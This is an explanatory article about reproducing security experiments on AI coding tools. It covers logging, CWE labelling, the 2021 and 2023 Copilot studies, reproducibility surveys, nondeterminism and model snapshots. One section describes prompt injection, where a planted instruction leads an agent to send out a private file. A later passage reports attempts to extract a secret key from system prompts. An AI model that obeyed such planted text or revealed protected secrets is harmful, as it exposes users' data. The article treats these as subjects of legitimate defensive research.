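# Reproducible Security Experiments on AI Coding Tools: Logging and Vulnerability Classification

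## What does it mean to reproduce a security experiment on an AI coding tool?

An AI coding tool uses a language model to write or edit code. A language model is a statistical model that has learned from large amounts of text and code to continue the text it receives. GitHub Copilot, released in 2021, began by suggesting the next few lines as a programmer typed. Newer tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work as agents, which read a project's files, change them, and run commands until the task is complete.

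Security researchers run experiments on AI coding tools because the code goes into working software, where a flaw can let an attacker in, and because an agent acts on the programmer's own computer, where an attacker who can influence it may do a lot of harm. An experiment is more useful if a second team can repeat it and get the same result. This is difficult because companies run the models on their own servers and change them, the same request produces different answers, and two competent people may disagree about whether a piece of code is insecure. Researchers therefore need to specify which parts of the experiment the second team should repeat before asking whether a published result holds up.

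### The layers of a coding tool

A coding tool has three layers: a model, a harness and the provider's servers. The model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open files or run commands on its own. The harness is the software around the model, which contains the standing instructions (the system prompt) and default settings, gives the model a set of tools, and controls which text reaches it. The servers run the model and return its output over the internet.

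The layers work together in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains for OpenAI's Codex. The harness builds a prompt from its instructions, its list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the server. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. The harness runs each tool call on the user's computer, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The loop ends when the model replies with a message instead of another call. A single request can lead to hundreds of calls, and each result becomes part of the next prompt, so a small early difference can make two attempts at the same task diverge.

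Researchers can see much of the harness. OpenAI publishes the source code of the Codex command-line program, including the instructions bundled for each model. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code saves each message, tool use and result in a plain text file on the user's machine. The harness also adds material that the user did not type in that session: project instruction files, notes about files that have changed on disk, and the opening part of a memory file kept from earlier sessions. Two researchers who type the same request can therefore send the model different prompts, and they will not notice the difference if they log only the request.

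Researchers can see little of what happens on the servers. In Codex, the user's side supplies the instructions and tool definitions, but the server sets the order of the prompt's first items and controls the system message, which has the highest priority. The model's reasoning comes back partly as a readable summary and partly as encrypted data, which researchers can store but not read. Outsiders have no information about the model itself beyond its name and its answers.

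A model's name is not enough to identify what a researcher tested, because the harness and the servers can each change while the name stays the same. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model works on a problem, from high to medium. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces part of a drop in quality to this change in the harness, and reports that the servers were unaffected. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a server routing error in August 2025 that, in its worst hour, sent 16% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs.

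### One experiment, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a tool writes a login page that is open to SQL injection. A login page has to look up the name and password that a visitor types, and an insecure one pastes the visitor's text straight into a command in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. The database may then treat part of that text as a command. An attacker may be able to log in as another user without the password, according to MITRE's *CWE-89*, the entry on SQL injection in a public catalogue of software flaws. The usual remedy is a parameterized query, which passes the visitor's text to the database separately, as data. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), an early study of Copilot, uses a login page of this kind as an illustration.

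The researcher first writes a task, such as a small web application with the login function missing or a plain-language request to add one. The starting files must not contain the flaw, and the task must allow both safe and unsafe solutions. Otherwise, the results reflect the task rather than the tool. A run is one attempt by one tool at one task under recorded settings. Because a tool's answers vary, the researcher makes multiple runs, say 25, each from a fresh copy of the project. A run's transcript is the ordered record of its messages, model calls, tool calls and results.

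Next, the researcher stores the code from every run exactly as the tool left it and computes a hash for each file, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character. The stored code stays the same even if the provider later changes the tool.

The stored code then goes to a detector, which is anything that decides whether code is insecure, including a person who reads it or a test that attacks the running page. Static analysis tools are a common choice. *Evaluating Bug Finders*, a paper on tool evaluations at the US standards institute NIST, says that these tools examine code without executing it and produce bug reports. GitHub explains that one such tool, CodeQL, turns the code into a database and runs queries on it to find problems.

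Each report that a detector produces is a finding, which may be wrong. A correct finding identifies a weakness, which MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the product. A login page that inserts user input directly into an SQL query has a weakness, but whether it has a vulnerability depends on the rest of the program, including whether an outsider can reach the page. Published papers do not always distinguish between the two terms. For example, Pearce and colleagues called code vulnerable if it showed the characteristics of a catalogued weakness, and did not test whether anyone could exploit it.

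The researcher labels the finding with a type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a hierarchical catalogue of weakness types that MITRE maintains. SQL injection, for example, is CWE-89. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists individual, publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, with one record for each (CVE Program, *About CVE*), so a flaw in a login page that exists only in a laboratory will not normally have a record. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that this score is not a measure of risk. The score also does not indicate how often a tool produces the flaw.

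The last step is to calculate the rate. Suppose that 20 of the 25 programs run and CodeQL flags 8 of those 20. The rate is 40% if you divide by working programs (8/20) and 32% if you divide by attempts (8/25). If a person then reviews the 8 findings and rejects 2 as false alarms, the rates fall to 30% and 24%. The same 25 programs can therefore give four different rates of SQL injection. If a paper reports one of them without its counting rule, a second team has to guess how it was calculated.

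### Attacks on the tool itself

The login experiment measures the security of the code that a tool writes. Other experiments measure how well the tool withstands attack. An agent reads text that its user did not write, such as files from strangers, web pages and the output of other programs. An attacker can plant instructions there, hoping the model will follow them, a technique that researchers call prompt injection. Suppose the project with the missing login page contains a planted instruction to send a private file to an outside address. The agent might write a flawless login page and also send the file, and a detector that examined only the finished code would find nothing wrong.

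The researcher needs to record which files the agent opened, which commands it tried to run, and what it sent over the network. Bolin points out that an agent's output includes the changes its tool calls can make to the computer it runs on, as well as its closing message. Some tool calls also affect remote systems. Claude Code copies each file before editing it so that the user can undo the change, but Anthropic notes that this does not work for actions on remote systems. Those actions may also leave no trace in the project folder.

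The record should also include permissions, because they help determine whether an attempted action succeeds. If the private file never leaves the computer, the model may have ignored the planted text, or it may have followed the text and been blocked by the harness. In the second case, the same model could leak the file under looser settings. Claude Code has a manual mode, which asks before editing files or running shell commands, and an automatic mode, in which a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. From version 2.1.283, automatic mode is the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions; earlier versions started in it only on certain subscription plans. Two teams could therefore run the same attack with default settings but test different defences.

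The scope of a defence also matters. Codex's sandbox limits which files and network connections a command can use, but it covers only the built-in shell tool. Third-party tools that the user connects have to enforce their own limits. A log entry that reads "sandbox on" would therefore be accurate but wouldn't show whether the sandbox restricted the attacker's access to the file.

### Why the standard definitions fit badly

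The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes much of the research in computing, awards badges to papers whose results another team has confirmed. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), results are *reproduced* when a different team obtains them, to a stated precision, with the same procedure and measuring system under the same operating conditions. For computational work, ACM takes this to mean that the team uses the original authors' artifacts, such as programs, data and scripts. Results are *replicated* when a different team obtains them with a different measuring system, which in computational work means artifacts that the team developed completely independently. ACM swapped the two terms in 2020, so badges from before the middle of May that year carry the opposite meanings.

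Neither definition requires identical output. "Stated precision" allows a tool to answer differently each time if the first team said how much variation to expect. But a second team that runs the original tasks and scripts on a hosted tool a year later cannot show that the system and its operating conditions are the same, so it has not reproduced the study in ACM's sense. It has not replicated the study either, because it used the first team's artifacts. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, where they tried to repeat 18 studies that used OpenAI's models. Because of changed models and imperfect research packages, their work fit neither definition, and they used the two words interchangeably.

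That is a reasonable solution for a single paper, but it obscures a difference that matters for security experiments. Two teams could both say they had "reproduced" a result after doing very different work. One team might use the authors' own artifacts, running their analysis script on their stored code, and may well get the same number without ever starting the coding tool. The other might generate all the code afresh, which is far more demanding.

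### Re-analysis, rerun and replication

It is clearer to name a repetition by what the second team keeps from the original study. In a *re-analysis*, the team checks the hashes of the frozen outputs and applies the detectors and labels again, without generating any new code. For the login page, it uses the same 25 files, CodeQL version and counting rule. If the team also gets 40%, the published figure follows from the stored code. The figure may still be wrong, since a detector that missed a flaw once will probably miss it again, and the result doesn't show whether the tool would write such code today. If the team gets a different figure, the cause is the files, the detector, the labels or the arithmetic, not the tool, and the two teams can go through the 25 files one at a time to find it.

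A *rerun* generates the code again with the same tool version and settings. A similar rate of flagged programs suggests that the rate is typical of that version and not a fluke of one run. A different rate is harder to interpret. Chance alone can produce a large difference. If the true rate is 40% and each program is an independent draw, a set of 20 programs will contain between 4 and 12 flagged ones about 96% of the time, so a second team could report 20% or 60% even if nothing had changed. The cause may also be a setting that nobody wrote down, or a change on the servers that left the version name the same. For a hosted tool, "the same version" can only mean the same in every respect that the researchers could observe.

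A *replication* repeats the study with new data, a different tool version or independently built materials. Agreement between the two studies supports a broader claim, such as that coding tools in general often write login pages open to SQL injection. The support is stronger when the studies have less in common, because two studies that rely on the same CodeQL query may share its mistakes. A failed replication shows that the older figure does not carry over to the new conditions, but it does not refute the original study. If a 2026 tool always writes parameterized queries, that is no reason to doubt that a 2021 tool often failed to write them. A team that changes the tool, the tasks and the detector all at once will also not know which change caused the different result.

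The same distinctions apply to attacks on the tool, except that the data are transcripts instead of code. A second team can re-analyse an attack by applying the original success criterion to the recorded actions. To rerun the attack, the team must also restore the planted text, the permissions and the network access. The second team can't do either if the first team kept only the finished code.

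## What happened when published results were repeated?

Two years after Pearce and colleagues measured the security of Copilot's code, another team repeated about a third of their study and concluded that the tool had improved. Both papers include enough detail to check that conclusion, which depends heavily on differences in how the two teams detected and counted flaws.

### The 2021 study of Copilot

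Pearce and colleagues tested Copilot in 2021, when it was still a technical preview. They wrote 89 scenarios, which are short unfinished programs that Copilot could complete either safely or with a particular weakness. They asked for 25 suggestions per scenario. After removing duplicates and code that would not compile, they had 1,689 programs and judged about 40% of them vulnerable.

That figure is an average over three experiments with different results. The largest had 54 scenarios in Python and C, covering 18 of the 25 weakness types on MITRE's 2021 list of the most dangerous. In that experiment, 44% of the programs were vulnerable. The rate was 37% in the experiment with 17 versions of one SQL injection task, and 28% in the one with 18 tasks in Verilog, a hardware design language.

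The SQL injection experiment also showed how strongly the surrounding code affects the result. With the basic version of the task, 6 of 25 programs were vulnerable. When the researchers added a safe database function to the same file, 0 of 18 were vulnerable, compared with 17 of 18 when they added an unsafe one. Another team could have chosen an equally reasonable set of scenarios and gotten a very different average.

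The researchers checked the programs with CodeQL where they could and read the rest themselves. They looked only for the weakness that each scenario targeted, so a program with some other flaw counted as safe. They also gave unfinished code the benefit of the doubt, so a program counted as safe if Copilot built an unsafe database command but stopped before using it. They did not check whether the code did what the prompt asked. These rules make the 40% a conservative estimate in some respects, although the researchers acknowledged that CodeQL may have flagged some safe programs.

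The researchers could record little about the tool. The Copilot preview had no version number. Users could change settings such as the temperature, which controls how much the suggestions vary, but could not see the default values, which the researchers used. They warned that the company might retrain Copilot and that the same prompt could give different answers at different times, so they archived every suggestion. Other teams can re-analyse the archived suggestions, although nobody can rerun the study.

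Readers can check the paper's overall percentage without the archive because the researchers published the counts behind it. The three experiments found 477, 152 and 56 vulnerable programs, for a total of 685 out of 1,689, or 40.56%. The paper gives 40.73%, a trivial difference.

### The 2023 replication

In *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023) used a newer version of Copilot to repeat the 29 Python scenarios from the largest experiment. According to the abstract, the share of vulnerable suggestions fell from 36.54% to 27.25%, but the introduction gives the fall as 35.35% to 25.06%.

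Their results table accounts for most of these numbers. For the newer Copilot, it lists 411 programs, of which 112 were vulnerable (27.25%). The 25.06% figure is 112 divided by 447, a total that appears in their discussion. They do not explain where the additional 36 suggestions came from. For the older Copilot, the table lists 572 programs, of which 209 were vulnerable (36.54%). No combination of the published counts gives 35.35%.

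The older figure also contains a copying error. For scenario 798-2, the replication lists 22 programs with 1 vulnerable, the same numbers as in the row above it, but Pearce and colleagues reported 21 programs with 11 vulnerable. Correcting that row raises the 2021 rate for Python to 219 of 571, or 38.35%, which is the figure in the original paper. The fall is then about 11 percentage points instead of 9.

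Copilot was not the only thing that changed between the two studies:

| | 2021 study | 2023 replication |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | technical preview, no version number | version 1.77.9225 of the editor plug-in |
| CodeQL | 2.5.7 | 2.12.4 |
| Queries for hard-coded credentials and for unpacking archives | custom queries | other queries for the same weakness types |
| Suggestions per scenario | 25 requested | up to 55, collected over several requests |
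| Duplicates | same sequence of tokens | same syntax tree, ignoring names |
| Code that does not compile | repaired if a simple edit was enough, otherwise discarded | discarded |
| "Top" suggestion | highest confidence score | first suggestion in the first request |
| Judgements by hand | original researchers | two members of the new team |

Some of these changes were unavoidable. The old custom queries did not work with the newer CodeQL. Copilot returned a random number of suggestions each time, regardless of the setting, so the team had to query it repeatedly. It also no longer displayed confidence scores. The version number identifies only the plug-in on the researchers' computer, not the model on GitHub's servers.

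The rule for removing duplicates can greatly change the measured rate of insecure suggestions. The 2021 rule compares tokens, which are small units of code such as names and brackets, so it keeps both programs when two differ only in a variable name. The 2023 rule compares syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code, and ignores names, so it keeps only one. If Copilot gives ten suggestions, of which eight are the same insecure program with different variable names and two are distinct safe programs, the 2021 rule gives a rate of 8 in 10 and the 2023 rule gives 1 in 3.

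The stricter rule left some scenarios with very little data. In scenario 200-1, a login task, the 2021 study had 25 programs and the replication had one, because most of the new suggestions contained syntax errors or resembled each other. The table lists 6 of 25 programs as vulnerable in the 2021 study and 0 of 1 in the replication, but one program is too few to show whether the rate changed.

### Why Copilot cannot take all the credit

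Scenario 798-0 shows the difficulty most clearly. It asks for code that checks whether a website user is a moderator, and the weakness is a hard-coded credential, such as a password written directly into the program. This weakness appeared in 11 of 22 programs in 2021 and in none of 12 in 2023. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If each program still had an independent 50% chance of having the flaw, all 12 programs would be free of it about once in 4,000 tries.

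The zero has at least two possible explanations. Copilot may have improved, as GitHub announced in February 2023 that it had a new filter against insecure code, aimed at hard-coded credentials, SQL injection and path injection. Majdinasab and colleagues had also replaced the CodeQL query for this weakness, and the new query may be less sensitive. They name the change of CodeQL version as one reason for the different result.

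The results for the filter's other targets are only weak evidence of its effect. CodeQL flagged none of the 47 programs in the three hard-coded credential scenarios, but it flagged 23 of 52 in the three SQL injection scenarios, compared with 33 of 57 in 2021. If the filter caused the hard-coded credential findings to disappear, it worked far less well on SQL injection, which it was also meant to catch.

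Running the replacement query on the 22 programs that Pearce and colleagues archived could separate the two explanations. If it flagged the same 11 programs as the old query, the new query would be about as sensitive, and most of the improvement would be due to Copilot. If it flagged none, the zero in 2023 would not be evidence that Copilot had improved. The replication does not report this test.

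The hand-judged scenarios have a similar problem. In the three scenarios for CWE-522 (insufficiently protected credentials), Copilot had to write code that stores a user's password. A website should store only a hash of the password, calculated with a deliberately slow function, so that a thief who copies the database cannot quickly guess the password. The 2021 team counted a program as vulnerable if it used a weak method, such as the outdated MD5 function. The 2023 team state that they "did not consider the strength of the hashing algorithm", although elsewhere they describe the flaw as the use of a weak hash. In one of the three scenarios, they also counted programs with errors as not vulnerable. The 2021 team counted 40 of 61 programs as vulnerable, and the 2023 team counted 3 of 46.

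The table groups the 29 scenarios by how the teams judged them, to show where the fall occurred. Its 2021 column uses the corrected count for scenario 798-2.

| How the teams judged the code | Scenarios | Vulnerable, 2021 | Vulnerable, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, no replaced query reported | 13 | 81 of 263 (31%) | 74 of 216 (34%) |
| CodeQL, query replaced | 4 | 30 of 72 (42%) | 0 of 53 (0%) |
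| By hand, password storage | 3 | 40 of 61 (66%) | 3 of 46 (7%) |
| By hand, all other weaknesses | 9 | 68 of 175 (39%) | 35 of 96 (36%) |
| All | 29 | 219 of 571 (38%) | 112 of 411 (27%) |

Without the two groups whose criteria changed, the rate goes from 34% (149 of 438) to 35% (109 of 312), so the whole fall in the overall rate comes from the seven scenarios in those groups. The number of scenarios with a vulnerable top suggestion, the one a programmer is most likely to accept, fell from 11 to 5 across all 29 scenarios, but only from 6 to 5 in the other 22.

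The published counts are compatible with either a moderate improvement in Copilot or almost none. The pooled rate gives more weight to scenarios with more surviving programs, and the new rule for duplicates changed those weights. If each of the 22 scenarios counts equally, the average rate falls from 36% to 27%. Copilot may also have improved on credentials and passwords, which this comparison leaves out.

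The share of vulnerable programs rose in some cases. For CWE-502, the unsafe loading of outside data, it rose from 20 of 68 to 35 of 57. For scenario 306-2, missing authentication, it rose from 4 of 10 to 19 of 32. CodeQL cannot explain the rise in 306-2, because both teams judged those programs by hand. But different people made the judgements, and chance could easily produce such a rise because the first set had only 10 programs.

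The two teams may not have used the label 306-2 for the same task. Pearce and colleagues describe it as a settings page and give the label 306-0 to a page for changing an email address. Majdinasab and colleagues print the email task under 306-2. If that task is Pearce and colleagues' 306-0, the rise is from 4 of 22 to 19 of 32, which would rarely happen by chance. Majdinasab and colleagues' printed examples for SQL injection and for loading data show similar mismatches. These mismatches make comparisons between single scenarios unreliable, but they do not affect the totals for each weakness type.

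Comparisons between studies that used different materials are weaker still. In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) took 153 real cases in which a programmer had introduced a vulnerability into C or C++ code, and asked Copilot to write the same piece. Copilot repeated the human flaw in 33.3% of cases and wrote the later fix in 25.5%. The remaining 41.2% of suggestions matched neither version, and the researchers did not determine whether those were secure, so the 33.3% figure does not show an improvement on 40%. They noted that access to earlier versions of the model would let researchers study how the tool changes.

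### An attempt to repeat 18 studies

The Copilot replication is a single case. Angermeir and colleagues studied reproducibility more broadly, in software engineering research that uses language models. They started with 85 papers from two major 2024 conferences, ICSE and ASE. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 came with code and data that looked usable. The team could run the code for only five of the 18. They fully reproduced none, partly reproduced two, and failed to reproduce three.

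Fifty of the 85 papers dropped out before anyone ran a model, because 35 provided no code or data and 15 provided packages too incomplete to recover. Eight papers identified their model only by terms such as "ChatGPT" or "LLM", and only 29 reported the temperature. The team wanted to test what an independent group could do with the published material, so it did not ask the original authors for help. A few emails to them might have been enough to get some of the other 13 packages working.

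For the five that worked, Angermeir and colleagues repeated each experiment up to 30 times or until the cost reached $500. They could not calculate how many runs each study needed, since the variation differs between models and tasks, so they chose 30 as a practical compromise. The cost limit affected only one study, in which Pan and co-authors had tested how well models translate programs between programming languages. Each run cost about $30, so Angermeir's team stopped after 15.

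They then checked whether the originally published value would be a likely result of the repeated runs. They used a Bayesian bootstrap, which gives random weights to the observed results, calculates percentiles from the weighted results, and repeats this 10,000 times. The averages of the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles form a 95% interval. If the published value lay inside the interval, they considered it likely to be reproducible. In the translation study, the published success rate for Python programs was 79.9%, which is much too far above the interval of 45.6% to 55.3% to be ordinary variation between runs.

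The interval is a limited test because it describes how much results vary in the new setup, which often used a different model version. The original translation paper identified its model only as "GPT-4", so the team had to pick a snapshot. An original value outside the interval shows that the new setup rarely produces that result, but not whether the cause is the model, a missing setting or a mistake in the original. A value inside the interval is weak support if the interval is very wide. The two security studies show both problems.

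**Insecure regular expressions.** A regular expression is a pattern that a program uses to search or check text, for example to test whether an email address has the right form. Some patterns take an extremely long time on certain inputs, and an attacker can use such an input to make a program stop responding. This is called a regular expression denial of service (ReDoS) attack. Siddiq and co-authors had asked language models to write regular expressions from plain English descriptions, and had measured whether the patterns were correct and how often they were vulnerable to ReDoS.

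One of the original models was no longer available when Angermeir and colleagues began repeating the study. The original paper named the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the published code did not specify it, and the team used a later version. The code for evaluating the results was missing, so they rebuilt it from the documentation. Of the 26 published values, 5 fell inside the intervals from the team's 30 runs and the other 21 fell outside.

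Four of the five values inside the intervals were measures of vulnerability, so the security results were reproduced somewhat better than the correctness results. For instance, the published score for vulnerable patterns with one attempt per task was 0.28, and the repeated runs gave between 0.25 and 0.45. The team regarded such narrow ranges as a sign of stability, although the highest score was nearly twice the lowest. The choice of detector seems to have mattered more. With ten attempts per task, the vulnerability scores ranged from 1.31 to 2.36 with the detector ReScue and from 8.77 to 11.40 with another, ReDoSHunter.

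Zhou and co-authors tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could find vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. Angermeir and colleagues repeated eight of the prompt designs with GPT-3.5, 30 times each, for about $36. They left out GPT-4 and three prompt designs that failed on long inputs. The original paper also did not specify the model version. About two thirds of the published values lay inside the intervals, and the team counted the study as partly reproduced.

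They advised caution about this result because some measures varied so much. Precision, the share of flagged programs that are vulnerable, ranged from 50% to 82.35% across runs of one prompt design, with the same model and prompt. The published value of 75.2% fell inside the interval, but so would almost any value from 54% to 81%. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, ranged only from 50% to 54.15% for the same design.

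A likely reason for the contrast is that the model flagged few programs. Precision depends only on the flagged programs, so a few different answers can change it a lot, while accuracy is averaged over the whole test set. For example, 14 correct flags out of 17 would give the precision of 82.35%. The original authors ran their experiment twice to allow for variation, but two runs could easily have missed a range this wide.

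Angermeir and colleagues also recorded the problems they found in the 18 packages, including some they fixed. A package can appear in more than one row.

| Problem | Packages affected, of 18 |
|---|---|
| Missing files, such as scripts or modules | 6 |
| Missing or conflicting versions of supporting software | 6 |
| Errors in the code, such as file paths that exist only on the author's computer | 5 |
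| Model withdrawn by the provider | 5 |
| Incomplete instructions | 4 |
| Code that does not run | 2 |
| No handling of errors, for example in long experiments | 2 |
| Withdrawn external service | 1 |

Of these problems, only the withdrawal of models is specific to commercial language models. Authors could have prevented most of the others by testing their package on a clean computer before publishing it. A complete package would not have guaranteed the same numbers, as the five working studies show, but it would have let a second team check them.

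The sample includes only OpenAI's models, and the seven ASE papers were chosen because they carried artefact badges, so the proportions do not describe the whole field. None of the five working studies tested a coding agent, and a study that did would give a second team more to restore.

### How often papers identify the model

A missing model version came up repeatedly in these attempts, and it is common in security research too. In *Chasing Shadows*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, Evertz, Risse and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers independently checked each paper for nine methodological problems, or "pitfalls", and then discussed their disagreements.

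The most common pitfall was failing to identify the exact model used, for example by giving a general name such as GPT-4 without the snapshot. This problem was present throughout 53 of the 72 papers (73.6%) and in part of another 9, and none of the 62 discussed it. By comparison, about 21% of the papers that might have tested a model on data from its own training acknowledged that risk. Leaving out the snapshot matters because snapshots that share a general name can give quite different results, as the same team found by experiment.

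Papers on secure code generation contained an average of 17.78% of the nine pitfalls, compared with 23.70% for papers on vulnerability detection and 27.78% for papers on vulnerability repair. Only papers on fuzzing, which tests programs with large numbers of unusual inputs, had a lower average, at 15.28%.

This comparison includes only five papers about secure code generation. Each paper could have up to nine pitfalls, so the 17.78% average corresponds to 8 of a possible 45. One more would have raised the average to 20%, slightly above the averages for the two groups of papers on the security and safety of language models themselves. Because the average combines all nine pitfalls, it does not show how many of the five papers identified their model.

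Neither Evertz and colleagues nor Angermeir and colleagues looked at papers published after 2024, but two later counts suggest that reproducibility has not improved much since then. In *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) examined 640 papers published from 2020 to 2025 and found versioning problems in 39.0% of the papers from 2024 and 40.8% of those from 2025. Only 11.2% of the 2025 papers had none of the reproducibility problems they looked for.

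Those percentages are lower than the 73.6% in Evertz and colleagues, but the two surveys counted different things. Siddiq and colleagues also marked papers down for omitting the versions of their datasets or supporting software, which should make their percentages higher. But they are lower, so Siddiq and colleagues probably accepted less exact descriptions of the model. Their comparison between 2024 and 2025 is more informative than a comparison between the two surveys, since they used the same criteria in both years and most of the papers came from the same three conferences.

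*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), the most recent count, audited evaluations of language models published up to April 2026 across applied research, including medicine, law and education as well as coding. Only 18.4% of the full papers examined gave the date of the evaluation. For a hosted tool, the date may be the best remaining clue to what the researchers tested, because readers can use it to look up which versions the provider offered at the time. Among full papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before they answer, 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on or off.

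None of these later counts separates security experiments on coding tools from other research, so the current rate for such experiments is unknown.

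## Why can a closed commercial tool not be held still?

Better reporting would have spared Angermeir and colleagues a lot of guesswork, but it would not have restored the tools that the original researchers used. A team can write down every setting and still find, a few months later, that the same settings give different results or that the provider no longer accepts them. Researchers can prevent some of these changes, can only record others, and cannot see a few at all.

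### Chance and rounding

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. On shared servers, the same prompt often gives different answers even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token and the answer should stay the same.

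Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

A model's probabilities depend on an enormous number of additions. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software may add the numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Changing the order can change the rounding slightly, and when two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one has the higher probability. The batch size depends on how busy the service is, which no single user can know or control.

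Thinking Machines, an AI company, measured the effect in 2025 on Qwen3-235B, a model that anyone can download. The company asked it 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City. In the login page, a similar near-tie could decide whether the model writes a parameterized query or pastes the visitor's text into the command.

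When the company switched to routines that keep the order of additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. A provider could therefore offer repeatable output, but researchers can set it up themselves only with a model they run on their own machines.

Even then, the hardware can change the results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that one small reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% and its answer length by up to 9,000 tokens, depending on the type and number of processors and the batch size, even though the model always chose the most likely token. Reasoning models are especially susceptible because they generate long chains of text, in which an early rounding difference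 can grow. Both measurements come from open models because outsiders cannot control the batches on a commercial server, and the size of the effect in Claude Code or Codex is unknown.

Researchers also can't set the temperature on the newest Claude models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature and two other settings that shape the random choice (top_p and top_k) as removed from the October 21, 2026 version of its API, which programs use to send requests directly to a model. A request that includes any of them now returns an error. Earlier versions of the API reject non-default values for Claude 4.7 and later models. A researcher who wants temperature 0 on Claude therefore has to use an old API version and an older model such as Opus 4.6. A fixed seed, which makes software repeat the same random draws, would not solve the problem on any hosted model, because the probabilities shift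 with the batch. With a current Claude model, researchers can only repeat the run and report how much the results vary.

### One name, several models

A snapshot is a dated version of a model, such as gpt-4-0613, that the provider says it will not change. An alias is a name that the provider can point to different snapshots over time.

Evertz and colleagues tested how much a missing snapshot matters by rebuilding an earlier experiment that had used "GPT-4" to detect hateful posts on X. They ran it with three versions that a reader might have picked. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the model found.

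| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 88.7% | 87.1% | 82.1% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 77.2% | 95.5% | 41.0% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 82.5% | 88.1% | 61.5% |

The two later versions used a narrower definition of hate. The oldest version classified one insulting post about an unvaccinated person as hatred of a group, while GPT-4.1 classified it as toxic but not hateful, on the grounds that it did not incite violence or hatred. Although this task did not involve code, a study that uses a model to judge whether code is insecure runs the same risk. A change of version could halve the number of findings while the code stayed the same.

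The experiment shows the danger of a loose name like "GPT-4" better than the danger of an alias. GPT-4.1 is a separate model, and Evertz and colleagues list gpt-4-0125-preview under GPT-4 Turbo elsewhere in the paper. Their second experiment is a better test of the alias problem because it compares snapshots of the same model. They put a secret key in the system prompt, told the model to keep it confidential, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it with 16 types of attack.

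| Model | Successful attacks, oldest snapshot to newest |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.63%, 16.11% |
| GPT-4 | 9.56%, 8.05% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.81%, 2.13%, 2.31% |
| GPT-4o | 1.01%, 0.10%, 0.20% |

The newer snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key more than three times as often as the older one. The differences for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are small enough that they could be due to chance. Changing the snapshot therefore does not always affect the results, but nobody can predict when it will.

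Researchers can usually keep the model constant by requesting a snapshot instead of an alias. This is harder when the provider doesn't clearly distinguish the two. The names of newer Claude models, such as claude-opus-5-5, contain no date, for example. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* introduced two names for approved security users, daybreak-blue-latest and daybreak-red-latest. Names ending in "latest" are a poor choice for a study that others will want to rerun.

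Output can also change while the model's name stays the same. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, text from Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos 5 carries a watermark as of November 3, 2026, months after those models went on sale. If the watermark influences the choice of tokens, as many text watermarks do, answers from before and after that date are not strictly comparable. A researcher who knows the date of each run can at least check whether an experiment includes both.

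### Seven weeks in Claude Code

A snapshot fixes only the model, so the harness can still change. Anthropic traced users' spring 2026 complaints about Claude Code to three changes in the harness, the first of which lowered the default reasoning effort.

Anthropic made that change on March 4 because, at high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In its own tests, the change made the model slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change in the program and added reminders that users could choose a higher setting, but most users stayed at medium. Anthropic restored the high setting on April 7, after users said they would rather have better answers.

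The second cause was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has access to its reasons for each edit. On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to make resuming a session cheaper by deleting old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Instead, the program deleted it again on every later turn of that session. Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

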